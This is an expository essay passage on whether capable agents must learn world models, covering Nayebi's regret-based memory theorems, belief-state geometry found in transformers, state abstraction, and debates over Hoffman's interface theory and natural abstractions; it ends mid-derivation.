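In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model. As Richens and colleagues describe his view, a machine can behave intelligently by continually sensing and acting, without learning an explicit representation of its surroundings. They think their theorem removes a key motivation for model-free training, in which an agent learns which actions work without learning to predict their results. If a general agent has to learn a world model anyway, engineers have more reason to build one in from the start.

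The theorem is compatible with much of Brooks's position. It doesn't require an agent to have a separate part that represents the world, and Harwood and colleagues note that Brooks's argument leaves room for implicit models. An agent may also acquire its implicit model through model-free training, so the theorem gives no reason to expect such training to fail. It also has little bearing on simple machines that do one narrow job or respond only to the present moment.

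A defender of Brooks could also reply that an agent can consult the world when it needs to. The robot in the example must raise an arm before it touches the door. If it could first give the door a few trial pushes and learn from them, it could do well without knowing anything about that particular door beforehand. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that some learning on the spot will be necessary in environments too complicated to model in advance.

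The theorem therefore counts most strongly against Brooks's view when an agent must succeed at long and varied tasks on the first attempt. Richens and colleagues suggest that animals may have faced this pressure, because a failed attempt could kill them. But the theorem assumes that an agent can get from any state to any other, and death is irreversible, so extending the theorem to animals would need a further argument.

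## What must an agent remember when it cannot see everything?

An agent that sees only part of its surroundings can often compensate by remembering what it has seen and done. Suppose a nurse starting a shift finds that a patient's temperature is normal. If the patient took a fever-reducing drug an hour ago, the temperature has an 80% chance of rising above 38°C by evening. Otherwise the chance is 20%. The thermometer reading is the same in both cases, so the nurse needs the patient's history to know which probability applies.

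A belief state is the probability of each hidden state given everything the agent has observed and done. Engineers have known since the 1970s that an agent can act optimally by tracking its belief state and forgetting the rest of its history. As Nayebi points out, this proves only that a belief state is enough, so a successful agent might work without one.

An agent can manage some tasks without memory. Cifuentes gives an example that amounts to two identical-looking rooms, where the agent must push to leave the first and pull to leave the second. An agent with no memory and a fixed response to what it sees will always push or always pull, so it never gets out. If it tosses a coin each time to decide, it eventually gets out. A proof that memory is necessary has to use tasks where randomness and the like can't substitute for memory, and Nayebi uses bets that the agent places only once.

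### What a wrong bet costs

Suppose an agent must bet for or against some outcome. The better bet wins with probability $\tfrac12 + m$ and the worse one with probability $\tfrac12 - m$, where $m$ is the margin. The nurse's margin is 0.3, whether or not the patient took the drug. If the agent chooses the worse bet with probability $w$, its chance of winning is

$$V = (1-w)\left(\tfrac12 + m\right) + w\left(\tfrac12 - m\right) = \tfrac12 + m - 2mw.$$

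The best achievable chance is $V^* = \tfrac12 + m$, so the normalised regret is

$$\delta = 1 - \frac{V}{V^*} = \frac{2mw}{\tfrac12 + m} = w \cdot \frac{4m}{1+2m}.$$

Regret is therefore the probability of the wrong choice times $c(m) = 4m/(1+2m)$, which grows with the margin. The last column below shows how often an agent can choose wrongly if its regret is 0.03.

| Margin $m$ | Better bet wins | Factor $c(m)$ | Wrong choices at a regret of 0.03 |
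|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 55% | 0.18 | 16.5% |
| 0.1 | 60% | 0.33 | 9% |
| 0.3 | 80% | 0.75 | 4% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 1 | 3% |

We can infer a lot from low regret about how an agent bets when one outcome is much likelier, but little about how it handles near toss-ups. The equation holds for each bet separately, so it also holds on average over many bets. Nayebi therefore needs to assume only that average regret is low, whereas Richens and colleagues limited the agent's regret on every goal.

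### Average regret in a fully observed world

Nayebi starts with the robot and door from the previous section. The robot raises its left arm to bet that the door will open at most $k$ times in $n$ pushes, and its right arm to bet that it will open more than $k$ times. Nayebi lets the robot choose its arm at random. To estimate how often the door opens, an observer adds up the robot's probabilities of raising its right arm for every $k$ from 0 to $n$, subtracts a half and divides by $n$. If the door opens on 70% of pushes and $n$ is 5, a perfect robot raises its right arm for $k = 0, 1, 2$ and 3, and the estimate is $3.5/5 = 0.7$. A robot that raises the wrong arm a tenth of the time gives a sum of 3.8 and an estimate of 0.66.

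Let $\bar\delta$ be the robot's average regret over all such bets on all transitions. Nayebi proves that, for any margin $\gamma$ between 0 and ½, the average error of the estimates is at most

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\sqrt{\frac{1+2\gamma}{1-2\gamma}} + \frac{\bar\delta}{c(\gamma)},$$

plus a term that shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. With an average regret of 0.03, a margin of 0.3 and 1,000 pushes, this comes to about 0.10. More pushes reduce only the first term. The second never falls below $\bar\delta$, because an agent with low average regret may still be hopeless at predicting a few transitions.

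An average error of 0.10 can also be weak evidence of a world model. In an environment with 20 states, the probabilities of the possible next states add up to one, so they average 0.05. A robot that always raises its left arm knows nothing about its surroundings, but over many pushes its average regret is only about 0.05. An observer of this robot would estimate every probability as zero, with an average error of 0.05. Average regret is therefore evidence of a world model only if it is well below one divided by the number of states.

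The recovered probabilities predict the effects of actions, provided that choosing an action amounts to an intervention. They don't settle counterfactual questions about what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Nayebi proves this with an example that we can picture as two machines. Each has two buttons, a lamp and a hidden coin that it tosses before every press. On the first machine, the lamp lights on heads whichever button you press. On the second, the left button lights it on heads and the right button on tails. Either button lights the lamp half the time on both machines, so an agent can bet as well as possible without knowing which machine it is using. But suppose you press the left button and the lamp lights. If you had pressed the right one instead, the lamp would have lit on the first machine but not on the second.

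### Bets about future observations

When part of the world is hidden, different mechanisms can produce exactly the same observations, so we can't in general infer the mechanism from an agent's good performance. Nayebi asks instead what an agent must know about its own future observations. A test is a sequence of actions and a set of outcomes that count as success. For the nurse, one test would be to withhold further drugs until evening and see whether the temperature passes 38°C.

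The *predictive state* is the set of probabilities of success on all the tests, given the history so far. The idea comes from research on reinforcement learning, the training of agents by reward. Unlike a belief state, which refers to hidden states that a theorist has to postulate, it refers only to things the agent can do and observe. Anyone who knows the belief state and how the environment works can calculate the predictive state.

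The agent places its bet by setting a "report bit" to yes or no. The bit has no effect on the environment, which then runs through the test's actions either way. If the agent's average regret is $\bar\delta$, then at most a fraction $\bar\delta/c(\gamma)$ of all its bets are both wrong and on tests with a margin of $\gamma$ or more. For a regret of 0.03 and a margin of 0.3, this bound is 4% of all bets. If half of the tests have margins that large, the agent gets at most 8% of those wrong.

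Nayebi also requires the tests to include enough confident yeses and enough confident noes. Otherwise an agent could do well by always giving the same answer. Even with this condition, Harwood and colleagues' objection to the robot's goals also applies here, since the tasks are themselves predictions. The theorem adds a limit on how often the agent can be wrong, given its average shortfall in performance.

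These bets show which outcome is more likely but not by how much. Nayebi's counterexample is like a sealed box that will show either a green light forever or a red one forever. Green has a probability of 60% in one version and 90% in another. For both boxes, the best bet on any test is yes if a permanent green light would count as success and no if it wouldn't. An observer who saw every bet a perfect agent made therefore couldn't tell which box the agent faced.

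Offering the agent a range of alternatives solves this problem. Suppose it can bet on the green light or enter a lottery with a known chance of winning, and an observer tries ten lotteries with chances of 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%. A perfect agent prefers the light to six of the lotteries if green has a probability of 60%, and to nine of them if it has 90%. (The three ticket prices in the coin example for the Gooder Regulator theorem did the same job.) With $K$ evenly spaced lotteries and an average regret of $\bar\delta$, the estimated probability $\hat p$ satisfies

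$$\text{average of } (\hat p - p)^2 \;\le\; 2\bar\delta + \frac{1}{4K^2}.$$

With ten lotteries and no regret, the typical (root-mean-square) error is at most 0.05. An average regret of 0.03 raises this limit to 0.25, which is nearly the whole difference between the two boxes. To guarantee a typical error of at most 0.1, the average regret must be below 0.004.

Nayebi also gives conditions under which an observer can recover the rule that updates the agent's predictions after each action and observation. Predictions for a finite set of core tests must determine the predictions for all other tests through linear equations, and the observer must be able to query the agent after enough different histories. Nayebi expects this to be practical where people can reset the agent and its range of tasks is limited.

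### What forgetting costs

The theorem about memory considers two histories that end with the same observation, so the agent can't tell them apart by looking. Suppose the agent also aliases them, meaning that its memory doesn't distinguish them either, like a nurse who doesn't know whether the patient took the drug. It must then bet on a fever with the same probability $q$ in both cases. Betting on a fever is the better choice if the patient took the drug and the worse one if not, so the agent chooses wrongly with probability $1-q$ in the first case and $q$ in the second. These probabilities average one half whatever $q$ is, so the average regret over the two histories is at least $c(\gamma)/2$, or 0.375 for the nurse. Tossing a coin gives exactly this regret, since it wins half the time when the better bet would win 80% of the time.

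Now suppose a tester repeatedly draws a pair of histories and a test at random. Let $A$ be the proportion of draws in which the agent aliases the pair although the test calls for opposite bets, each with a margin of at least $\gamma$. Every such draw adds at least $c(\gamma)/2$ to the total regret, so

$$\bar\delta \;\ge\; A\,\frac{c(\gamma)}{2}, \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad A \;\le\; \frac{2\bar\delta}{c(\gamma)}.$$

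If the average regret is 0.03 and the margin is 0.3, $A$ is at most $0.06/0.75 = 0.08$, so at most 8% of the draws can be aliased histories that call for opposite confident bets.

The 8% is a share of all draws, including those where memory makes no difference. If only 5% of draws require opposite confident bets, an agent could forget all the distinctions involved and still have an average regret of 0.03. The theorem is useful only when the tester often asks about things the agent could have forgotten.

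The corridor with one cue is a special case. Given the sign, one turn is certain to succeed, so $c(\gamma) = 1$ and a policy that forgets the sign has an average regret of at least one half. The Gooder Regulator theorem also rules out aliasing, but it requires perfect performance, while Nayebi's theorem allows some failure. Nayebi's theorem sets only a lower limit on memory, though, so an agent that remembered its entire history would satisfy it too.

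### Separate tasks, changing conditions and matching memories

Nayebi derives three corollaries. The first, *informational modularity*, applies when the tests fall into separate blocks. For a block that makes up a proportion $p$ of the tests, the limit on aliasing becomes $2\bar\delta/(p\,c(\gamma))$. Suppose 80% of the nurse's tests concern drugs and 20% concern finding the way around the hospital. With the same regret and margin as before, the limit is 10% of draws from the drug tests and 40% of draws from the navigation tests, so the guarantee is weak for a block that seldom comes up. The agent has to keep the information that each block requires, but not necessarily in separate places.

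The second corollary covers changes in conditions that the agent can't currently see. *Towards a Science of Capable Autonomous Agents & Provable Safety* (Nayebi, 2026) gives the example of an animal that gathers food and then finds its way home. A nearby predator may change how the animal should do both, even after the predator has gone out of sight. If two such conditions, or regimes, call for opposite confident bets on the same test, the agent's memory must usually distinguish them. The limit is again 8% of draws for a regret of 0.03 and a margin of 0.3.

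Nayebi compares these regime-tracking variables to fear and alertness, and calls their function a "core primitive" of emotion that even competing theories of emotion share. The proof supports a weaker conclusion. Fear affects many activities at once, but an animal could satisfy the corollary with two unconnected records of danger, one for foraging and one for choosing a route. A heating controller that remembers whether the household is on holiday could also satisfy it. The comparison is about function, and Nayebi makes no claim about what such an agent would feel.

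The last corollary concerns two agents that face the same tests. Each history determines whether each test calls for a confident yes, a confident no or neither. If both agents' regret tends to zero, and neither remembers anything beyond what these classifications require, their memories are the same up to relabelling, so either agent's memory state can be worked out from the other's, although the translation might be arbitrarily complicated.

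This result also requires that whenever two histories have different lists, at least some of the tests justify opposite confident bets. Two patients whose chances of a fever are 80% and 50% might not meet this condition. Their lists differ because only the first patient's chance justifies a confident yes, but there may be no test that justifies opposite confident bets for the two patients. An agent could then confuse them without the regret that the proof relies on.

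### Who chooses the tests?

Nayebi accepts that no theorem can show that an agent must distinguish between states if none of its goals depends on the difference. In these proofs the theorist chooses which goals the agent is tested on, so applying the results to a real agent requires evidence that it was tested on similar goals during its upbringing or training.

The report bit makes this harder. Nayebi argues that it loses no generality, because any agent could privately commit to one of two plans before acting, but a private commitment affects survival or reward only if it changes what the agent does. If the nurse would give both patients the same care, remembering the drug brings no advantage, even if it would greatly improve a forecast. The corridor task avoids this difficulty because the agent bets by turning left or right.

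The test also determines what kind of fact the agent has to know. Cifuentes recovered the probabilities of hidden transitions from goals about hidden states, but left open what an observer could recover from goals about observations. Nayebi's lottery bets partly answer this question, since they recover the probabilities of future observations but not the hidden mechanism behind them.

The sequences of actions in the tests matter too. Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026), in *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, distinguish three kinds of world model. A model of the environment predicts what the agent will observe after any sequence of actions. A model of the agent predicts what the agent will do after any sequence of observations. A joint model predicts the actions and observations that the two actually produce together. The smallest accurate models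 of each kind can differ greatly in size.

One example is an agent trying to guess a hidden bit. One action, "reset", sets the bit by a coin toss, and the other, "hold", leaves it alone. After either action the agent gets an unreliable reading of the bit. If the readings are right 80% of the time, one reading justifies 80% confidence, two that agree justify 94%, and three that agree justify 98.5%. An agent that keeps holding can accumulate evidence forever, so a model that covers every possible sequence of actions needs infinitely many states.

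Now suppose the agent always resets after one or two holds. The joint model then needs only five states. Baltieri and colleagues find that an environment model restricted to the actions this agent takes needs six, with the sixth marking any action the agent would never take. They prove that such a restricted model needs at most one more state than the joint model.

An agent therefore doesn't need to remember distinctions that would matter only after actions it never takes. As a result, a compact model inside a trained agent may be accurate only while the agent keeps to its usual behaviour. Nayebi's tester picks the actions, so passing the tests can require far more memory than the agent's usual behaviour does.

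### Looking for belief states in trained networks

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) looked for belief states in transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. They trained small transformers to predict the next symbol in sequences generated by hidden Markov models, which move at random between hidden states and emit a symbol at each move. The researchers could therefore calculate an ideal predictor's belief state after any sequence and look for it in the network.

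One of the processes Shai and colleagues studied has three hidden states, so each belief state consists of three probabilities and can be plotted as a point in a triangle. The points that an ideal predictor can reach form a fractal. Shai and colleagues fitted a linear map from the 64 activations in the network's final layer to these points, and the fitted points reproduced the fractal. When they shuffled the belief states so that each was paired with the wrong input, the fitted points collapsed into the centre of the triangle.

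In that process, the probabilities of the next symbol determine the belief state, so the network might have been representing only those probabilities. In a second process, different belief states can give the same next-symbol probabilities. This process emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. Remembering the first bit doesn't help to predict the second, but it does help to predict the third. Distances between the network's internal representations closely matched distances between belief states, with an $R^2$ of 0.95 (1 would be a perfect fit), compared with only 0.31 for distances between next-symbol predictions. The network had kept distinctions that would matter only for later symbols, and these were spread over several of its layers.

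These networks kept more than Nayebi's memory theorem requires, since it covers only distinctions that lead to opposite confident bets. This is probably because they were trained with the usual loss function for predicting symbols, which penalises any error in the probabilities, much as a full range of lotteries would. A network can therefore lower its loss by distinguishing a 60% chance from a 90% one.

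Theory doesn't explain why a linear map should be able to read the belief states. Shai and colleagues mention a transformer with hand-chosen weights that solves the second process perfectly without representing belief states linearly. It is also less clear what a transformer must remember than what a recurrent network must. A recurrent network carries an internal state from one step to the next, and an earlier proof shows that for optimal prediction this state must hold all the past information that helps predict the future. A transformer can consult the whole sequence at each step, so Nayebi's theorem requires only that the difference between two histories affect the output, not that the network store a summary.

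Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, studied how transformers calculate these beliefs. An ideal predictor would revise its belief after each symbol, but attention, the mechanism that gathers information from earlier symbols, handles them in parallel. Piotrowski and colleagues adjusted the equations of ideal prediction for this constraint and could then predict the attention patterns in detail. They concluded that the networks perform a partial form of Bayesian updating.

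Nayebi's corollary about informational modularity doesn't require separate storage, but training can produce separate storage anyway. In *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026), Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues trained transformers on a single stream of symbols that combined five independent processes, with no sign that there were five. A joint belief state for all five needs 242 dimensions, but separate beliefs about each need only ten in total. After training, about ten dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's activity. Early in training, networks tended towards separate beliefs even when the processes were linked and ignoring the links made predictions worse.

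In *Beliefs in feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) found the same separation when the symbols came from two simulated agents responding to each other. They also tested whether the network used these beliefs by replacing its belief about one agent with the belief that a different sequence would have produced. The network's predictions moved about 98% of the way to those the new belief implied. The method did not work for every process they tried.

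All of these networks learned from the same processes they were tested on. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) instead prompted six existing language models with 20,000-letter sequences from 40 hidden Markov models. At the best layer for each combination of language model and hidden Markov model, a linear map recovered the belief states with an $R^2$ between 0.83 and 0.99. Inserting a different belief state shifted the models' predictions towards those it implied, while inserting a random one didn't shift them towards the same target.

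A high $R^2$ from any probe may come partly from fitting the probe rather than from the network. Balcells and colleagues got surprisingly high values even from sequences in which each letter depended at most on the one before, though for most of the processes the real sequences gave higher values still. They also chose processes that the language models could predict well, so the results, like a selection theorem, concern only successful predictors. They couldn't establish whether the models' later predictions depend on the parts of the belief state that matter only for later letters. Nayebi's theorem is about this use of memory.

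## Which features of the world does it pay to represent?

The memory theorems set only a lower limit on what a successful agent must store. Real agents also have limited resources, since nerve cells use energy and a small network can represent only so many distinctions. When representation uses up limited resources, selection should also remove distinctions that don't help the agent succeed.

Suppose an otter comes across pools of ten different depths, all equally common. Fishing gives a reward of +1 at depths 4 to 7 and −1 elsewhere, because shallow pools have no fish and deep ones tire the otter out. Walking past gives 0. The otter's senses provide one bit, so it can sort pools into only two categories. If these are low (1 to 5) and high (6 to 10), each contains two good depths and three bad ones, so the otter does best by never fishing and gets 0. If the categories are good (4 to 7) and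 bad (the rest), it can fish only in the good pools and get an average of 0.4 per pool it comes across. It still can't tell the shallowest pool from the deepest, but this doesn't reduce its reward, because it does best to walk past both.

### Merging states

In reinforcement learning, a state abstraction is a rule that sorts states into categories and ignores the differences within each one. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a unifying framework that Lihong Li and colleagues proposed in 2006. The framework has five types of abstraction, each defined by what two states must have in common before an agent may merge them. One type requires the same dynamics and reward, another the same action values, and another the same best action.

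The strictest of these keeps everything needed to predict rewards and future categories. Let $\phi(s)$ be the category of state $s$, and $R(s,a)$ the reward for taking action $a$ there. As *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2020) sets out, $\phi(s_1) = \phi(s_2)$ then requires, for every action $a$ and category $c$,

$$R(s_1,a) = R(s_2,a) \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_{s' \in c} P(s' \mid s_1,a) = \sum_{s' \in c} P(s' \mid s_2,a).$$

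A looser rule merges two states if each action has the same value in both, where an action's value is the total reward the agent can expect after taking it. The loosest rule merges states that share a best action.

For example, a courier starts each day at one of three depots and takes either a parcel or a letter. A letter always earns £4 on collection.

| Depot | Pay for a parcel |
|---|---|
| North | £10 on collection |
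| East | £10 on delivery |
| South | £6 on collection |

The strictest rule keeps all three depots apart, because the money arrives at different times or in different amounts. If the courier doesn't mind waiting for the money, the action values at North and East are the same, so the second rule merges them. The third rule merges all three depots, since the parcel is the better choice at each of them.

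A courier who remembers only "take the parcel" does as well as any other until the task changes. If letters start to pay £8, the letter becomes the best choice at South, but only a courier who remembered the parcel's value there will notice. If a flood stops deliveries, the courier also needs to distinguish North from East. The looser abstractions therefore save memory but depend on the task staying the same.

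Merging states can also make planning harder. *Off-policy Evaluation with Deeply-abstracted States* (2024) uses a version of the second rule for a fixed policy, and notes that the merged states may no longer form a Markov decision process, in which the current state is enough to predict what happens next. For example, a courier who merges North and East can't tell from the category alone whether a parcel will pay immediately.

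*Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) applies the idea to neural networks. One can treat a network's internal features as a state abstraction and its remaining layers as calculating value from them. The question is then which inputs selection leads the features to merge.

### Wrong models with the right values

An agent that plans with a model can save effort in a similar way. Grimm (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argues that an agent with limited capacity should build a model that is useful for planning, even if it is otherwise inaccurate. Planning relies on the Bellman update, which estimates a state's value from the immediate reward plus the value of what comes next. A model with rewards $\tilde r$ and transition probabilities $\tilde p$ is value equivalent to an environment with $r$ and $p$ if

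$$\tilde r_\pi(s) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{\tilde p,\pi}[v(s')] \;=\; r_\pi(s) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{p,\pi}[v(s')]$$

for every state $s$, every policy $\pi$ in a chosen set and every value function $v$ in another. Here $\gamma$ is the weight on the next step.

Suppose a ferry lands at a northern or a southern harbour with equal probability. A trader's fish earn £10 in the north and nothing in the south, so they earn £5 on average. A model in which the ferry always lands at a third harbour, where fish would earn £5, gives the correct average but is wrong about every voyage. Suppose the trader also sells wool, which earns £10 in the north, nothing in the south and £9 at the third harbour. The model gives wool an average of £9, but the true average is £5. Each new value function adds an equation that the model has to satisfy, and with enough different value functions, only the true probabilities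 satisfy them all. This fits the result of Richens and colleagues, who needed many goals to recover a full model from an agent.

Grimm argues that value equivalence explains the success of several systems, including MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) adds that standard methods learn a model without regard to its purpose, so they may use capacity on irrelevant detail.

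### Does fitness beat truth?

The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman draws a much stronger conclusion about animals. In his interface theory of perception, the senses resemble a computer desktop, whose icons are useful but look nothing like the circuits behind them. Hoffman, Singh and Prakash conclude in *The interface theory of perception* that accurate perception survives only if fitness varies monotonically with the truth, meaning that more of something is always better or always worse. The otter's pools don't meet this condition, because the middle depths are best.

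*Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*, by Prakash, Stephens and colleagues, turned the idea into a theorem about two strategies. Each animal receives one percept for each territory or food on offer and picks one of these percepts. The "Truth" strategy works out the most probable state of the world behind each percept and picks the percept whose most probable state has the highest fitness. The "Fitness-only" strategy averages fitness over all the states that could lie behind each percept, weighted by their probabilities, and picks the percept with the highest average.

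Their example has three foods and two percepts.

| Food | Fitness | Probability given percept 1 | Probability given percept 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 1/13 | 1/5 |
| B | 4 | 9/13 | 1/5 |
| C | 3 | 3/13 | 3/5 |

The Truth strategy identifies percept 1 as food B and percept 2 as food C, so it chooses percept 1, which yields 5 on average. The Fitness-only strategy chooses percept 2, which yields 6.6 on average because it is more likely than percept 1 to be the very nutritious food A.

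If there are $|X|$ possible percepts, the theorem states that over all possible fitness functions and prior probabilities, Fitness-only strictly dominates Truth with a probability of at least

$$\frac{|X|-3}{|X|-1}.$$

The bound is one third for four percepts and 0.98 for 101. The proof counts the ways both strategies could have the same favourite percept, and treats the two favourites as unrelated. But a percept whose most likely food is very nutritious will tend to have a high average too, so the favourites should coincide more often than the proof assumes. If each percept can come from only one state of the world, the strategies are identical, however many percepts there are. The bound is therefore a poor guide to how often Truth would lose in nature.

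Another problem is that the theorem compares two strategies with the same senses. Both start from the probability of each food given the percept, but Truth then discards everything except the most likely food. Its defeat shows that acting on a single best guess can reduce fitness, but it doesn't show that accurate senses lose to inaccurate ones. Prakash and colleagues gave both strategies the same senses to put them on an equal footing, and they take the result as support for the interface theory.

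The otter is a better test of that theory because its two ways of sorting pools are different senses. In *Usefulness Drives Representations to Truth*, Martínez reconstructs one of Hoffman's models of this kind. An animal senses a quantity between 0 and 1 through four signals and chooses among three resources, which are most useful when the quantity is 0.5. The best set of signals that preserves the order of the quantity scores 0.48, while the best set overall, which groups values by usefulness, scores 0.67. Hoffman's conclusion therefore holds when there is one fixed goal.

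### More than one goal

Now suppose the otter also has to escape from dogs by diving into a pool. Diving scores +1 if the pool's depth is at least 6 and −1 otherwise. The good/bad split scores 0 on this task because half the pools in each category are deep enough. The low/high split scores 0.5, the maximum possible. If the two tasks are equally common, low/high averages 0.25, the most any one-bit split can achieve, and good/bad averages 0.2.

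To do both tasks perfectly, the otter needs four categories:

| Depth | Fish? | Dive? |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | No | No |
| 4–5 | Yes | No |
| 6–7 | Yes | Yes |
| 8–10 | No | Yes |

Neither task rewards the otter for knowing the depth itself. These categories still preserve the order of the depths, although the otter can't tell a depth of 8 from a depth of 10.

Martínez makes a similar argument using bark beetles, which choose trees by smell and bark colour. In his model, usefulness peaks at an odour concentration of 0.2 on dark bark and 0.8 on light bark, and the beetle can see which bark it is on. Signals that preserve the order of the concentrations yield 0.66, while the best signals tuned to usefulness yield 0.44. Part of the gain comes from using the signals flexibly, since the beetle looks for the lowest signal on dark bark and the highest on light bark. The ordered signals do better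 whenever the two peaks are further apart than roughly the standard deviation of each.

Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022) simulated the evolution of perception in *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*. Their animals sorted 11 amounts of a resource into two colours, red and green. Berke and colleagues counted perception as veridical, or accurate, if a single cut-off separated the colours. Each of 1,000 animals made 100 choices per generation, and those that earned more left more offspring, with occasional mutations. No task rewarded simply having more of the resource.

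| Number of possible tasks | Runs in which veridical perception won |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8% |
| 5 | 12% |
| 2,000 | 97% |

The variety of tasks mattered as well as their number. With only two tasks, veridical perception won in 10% of runs when the tasks were nearly identical and in every run when they were very different.

These results depend on two assumptions. The first is that perception stays the same when the goal changes. Berke and colleagues argue that human vision works this way, since a visual illusion persists after you learn that it is one, though they acknowledge that this is controversial. An otter that could switch between a fishing sense and a diving sense would need only one bit at a time. The second assumption is that similar amounts of the resource have similar payoffs. If payoffs varied randomly from one amount to the next, they expect that no way of sorting the amounts would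 have an advantage. Varied goals therefore favour an accurate sense of order only if the goals depend on that order.

"Veridical" also means little here, since most of the winners could tell only a large amount from a small one. Berke and colleagues suggest that the interface theory may suit animals with few goals, such as a dung beetle. Dalla Riva, in *Between Interface and Truth*, combines the two positions in one theorem. For states $w_1$ and $w_2$, let

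$$\sigma^2(w_1,w_2) = \mathbb{E}_f\big[(f(w_1)-f(w_2))^2\big],$$

where $f(w)$ is the payoff in state $w$ on a task drawn at random. If an animal has enough categories and uses the same ones for every task, it can estimate every payoff perfectly exactly when it separates all pairs with $\sigma^2 > 0$. It may merge the other pairs freely. For the otter, this gives the same four categories. A new task can add to the distinctions an animal needs but never removes one.

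### The price of a distinction

An animal may not be able to afford every useful distinction. Engineers use rate-distortion theory to study a similar problem in communication, where sending fewer bits (a lower rate) means more errors (distortion). For an agent that senses the state $W$ through a percept $X$, the trade-off is to choose the percept that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{payoff}] - \lambda\, I(W;X),$$

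where $I(W;X)$ is the mutual information between state and percept, and $\lambda$ is the price of a bit. A simpler version charges for capacity, which is $\log_2 M$ bits for $M$ categories. The table applies this version to an otter that fishes and dives equally often.

| Categories | Best split | Average payoff | Net of 0.1 per bit | Net of 0.22 per bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
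| 2 | 1–5, 6–10 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 1–5, 6–7, 8–10 | 0.35 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 1–3, 4–5, 6–7, 8–10 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.01 |

If the penalty per bit is below 0.2, the otter should have all four categories. Between 0.2 and 0.25 it should distinguish only low from high, and above 0.25 it does best with no sense of depth. Doubling every payoff has the same effect as halving the penalty. If the otter has only one bit and fishing makes up more than five-ninths of its encounters, the good/bad split is best again.

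Whether a variable survives selection thus depends on how often a task turns on it, how much is at stake and what it costs to carry. Dalla Riva's measure of error shows how the first two combine. If two states have probabilities $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$, merging them into one category raises the average squared error by

$$\frac{\pi_1\pi_2}{\pi_1+\pi_2}\,\sigma^2(w_1,w_2).$$

Suppose two states each occur 1% of the time and only one task in a hundred distinguishes them. If their payoffs on that task differ by 1, merging the states adds 0.00005 to the error. If the payoffs differ by 100, as they might when one state is a harmless snake and the other a deadly one, merging them adds 0.5. An animal can therefore safely ignore a rare distinction only if the difference in payoffs is small.

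Populations under selection can also lose useful distinctions when extra capacity carries no penalty, because mutations keep breaking them. Dalla Riva simulated populations with 11 states and 11 possible percepts, enough to tell every state apart. When the most similar pair of states had a $\sigma^2$ of about 1, about 65% of the population ended up distinguishing all 11. When that $\sigma^2$ was 0.22, about 15% did, and at 0.05 or less the share was close to zero. Yet the populations that distinguished the fewest states had the lowest average error, because the states they confused had almost the same payoffs.

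Dalla Riva points out that the theorem about which distinctions to keep in an optimal encoding applies to any optimiser, including gradient descent, but that the proof of convergence covers only natural selection. The simulations still suggest that a trained network with a low average loss may have merged states that differ in ways its training seldom tested. Such a network would do poorly on a new task that depends on the difference.

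## Do separately selected systems end up with the same variables?

If an animal's tasks determine which distinctions it keeps, two species might divide the same forest into quite different categories, but people seem to divide it in much the same way as one another. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, point out that babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must have picked out most of the likely meanings before hearing it.

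Wentworth's explanation is the natural abstraction hypothesis, which combines three claims. The first is that parts of the world that are far apart share little information, and a short summary can capture what they share. The second is that many kinds of agent learn to use these summaries. The third is that ordinary human concepts, such as "tree" and "car", are among these summaries. The claims can fail separately. For example, every AI system might use the same summaries while people use different ones.

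### What survives over a distance

An early result, the Telephone theorem, bears on the claim about far-apart parts. It applies to a chain of variables in which each depends only on the one before, as in the game where children whisper a message along a line. Information about the start of the chain never increases from one link to the next, and it can't fall below zero, so it eventually levels off. From then on, each link passes on all its remaining information about the start. In the limit, a quantity that stays the same from link to link carries all the surviving information.

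Suppose a line of children pass along the answers to two yes-or-no questions. Each child copies the first answer perfectly but gets the second wrong one time in ten. After 20 children, the first answer is unchanged, while the second is right 50.6% of the time, barely better than a coin toss. Similarly, collisions in a sealed box of gas scramble the motion of each molecule but leave the total energy unchanged.

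A detailed 2023 critique of Wentworth's programme argued that the theorem doesn't prove that the surviving summary is short, since a line of children who could copy an encyclopaedia perfectly would satisfy it. Wentworth agreed that he had overstated this because he had relied on intuitions from physics. The critics also objected to the infinite limit. You can see how fast a gear is turning from across a room, but not from another galaxy, so the theorem discards the gear's speed along with the jiggling of its atoms. It also discards most things that people have words for, because they too can be detected only from a limited distance.

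### Mediation and redundancy

Wentworth and Lorell's later theorems need neither a chain nor an infinite distance. They concern latents, meaning variables that an agent's model uses to explain its observations but that the agent doesn't observe directly. Suppose somebody tosses a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times. Call the two batches $X_1$ and $X_2$. A variable $\Lambda$ is a natural latent over them if it meets two conditions:

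- *Mediation*: once you know $\Lambda$, neither batch tells you anything more about the other.
- *Redundancy*: either batch alone is enough to determine $\Lambda$.

The coin's bias meets the mediation condition exactly, since the tosses are independent once you know it. It comes close to meeting the redundancy condition, because either batch gives a good estimate of it. The temperature of a gas is similar. You can measure it in any small region, and once you know it, the molecules in one region give almost no further information about those in another.

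The main theorem is that a variable which meets the mediation condition determines every variable which meets the redundancy condition. Let $\Lambda$ be a mediator, and let $\Lambda'$ be something you can work out from either batch, so that

$$\Lambda' = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2).$$

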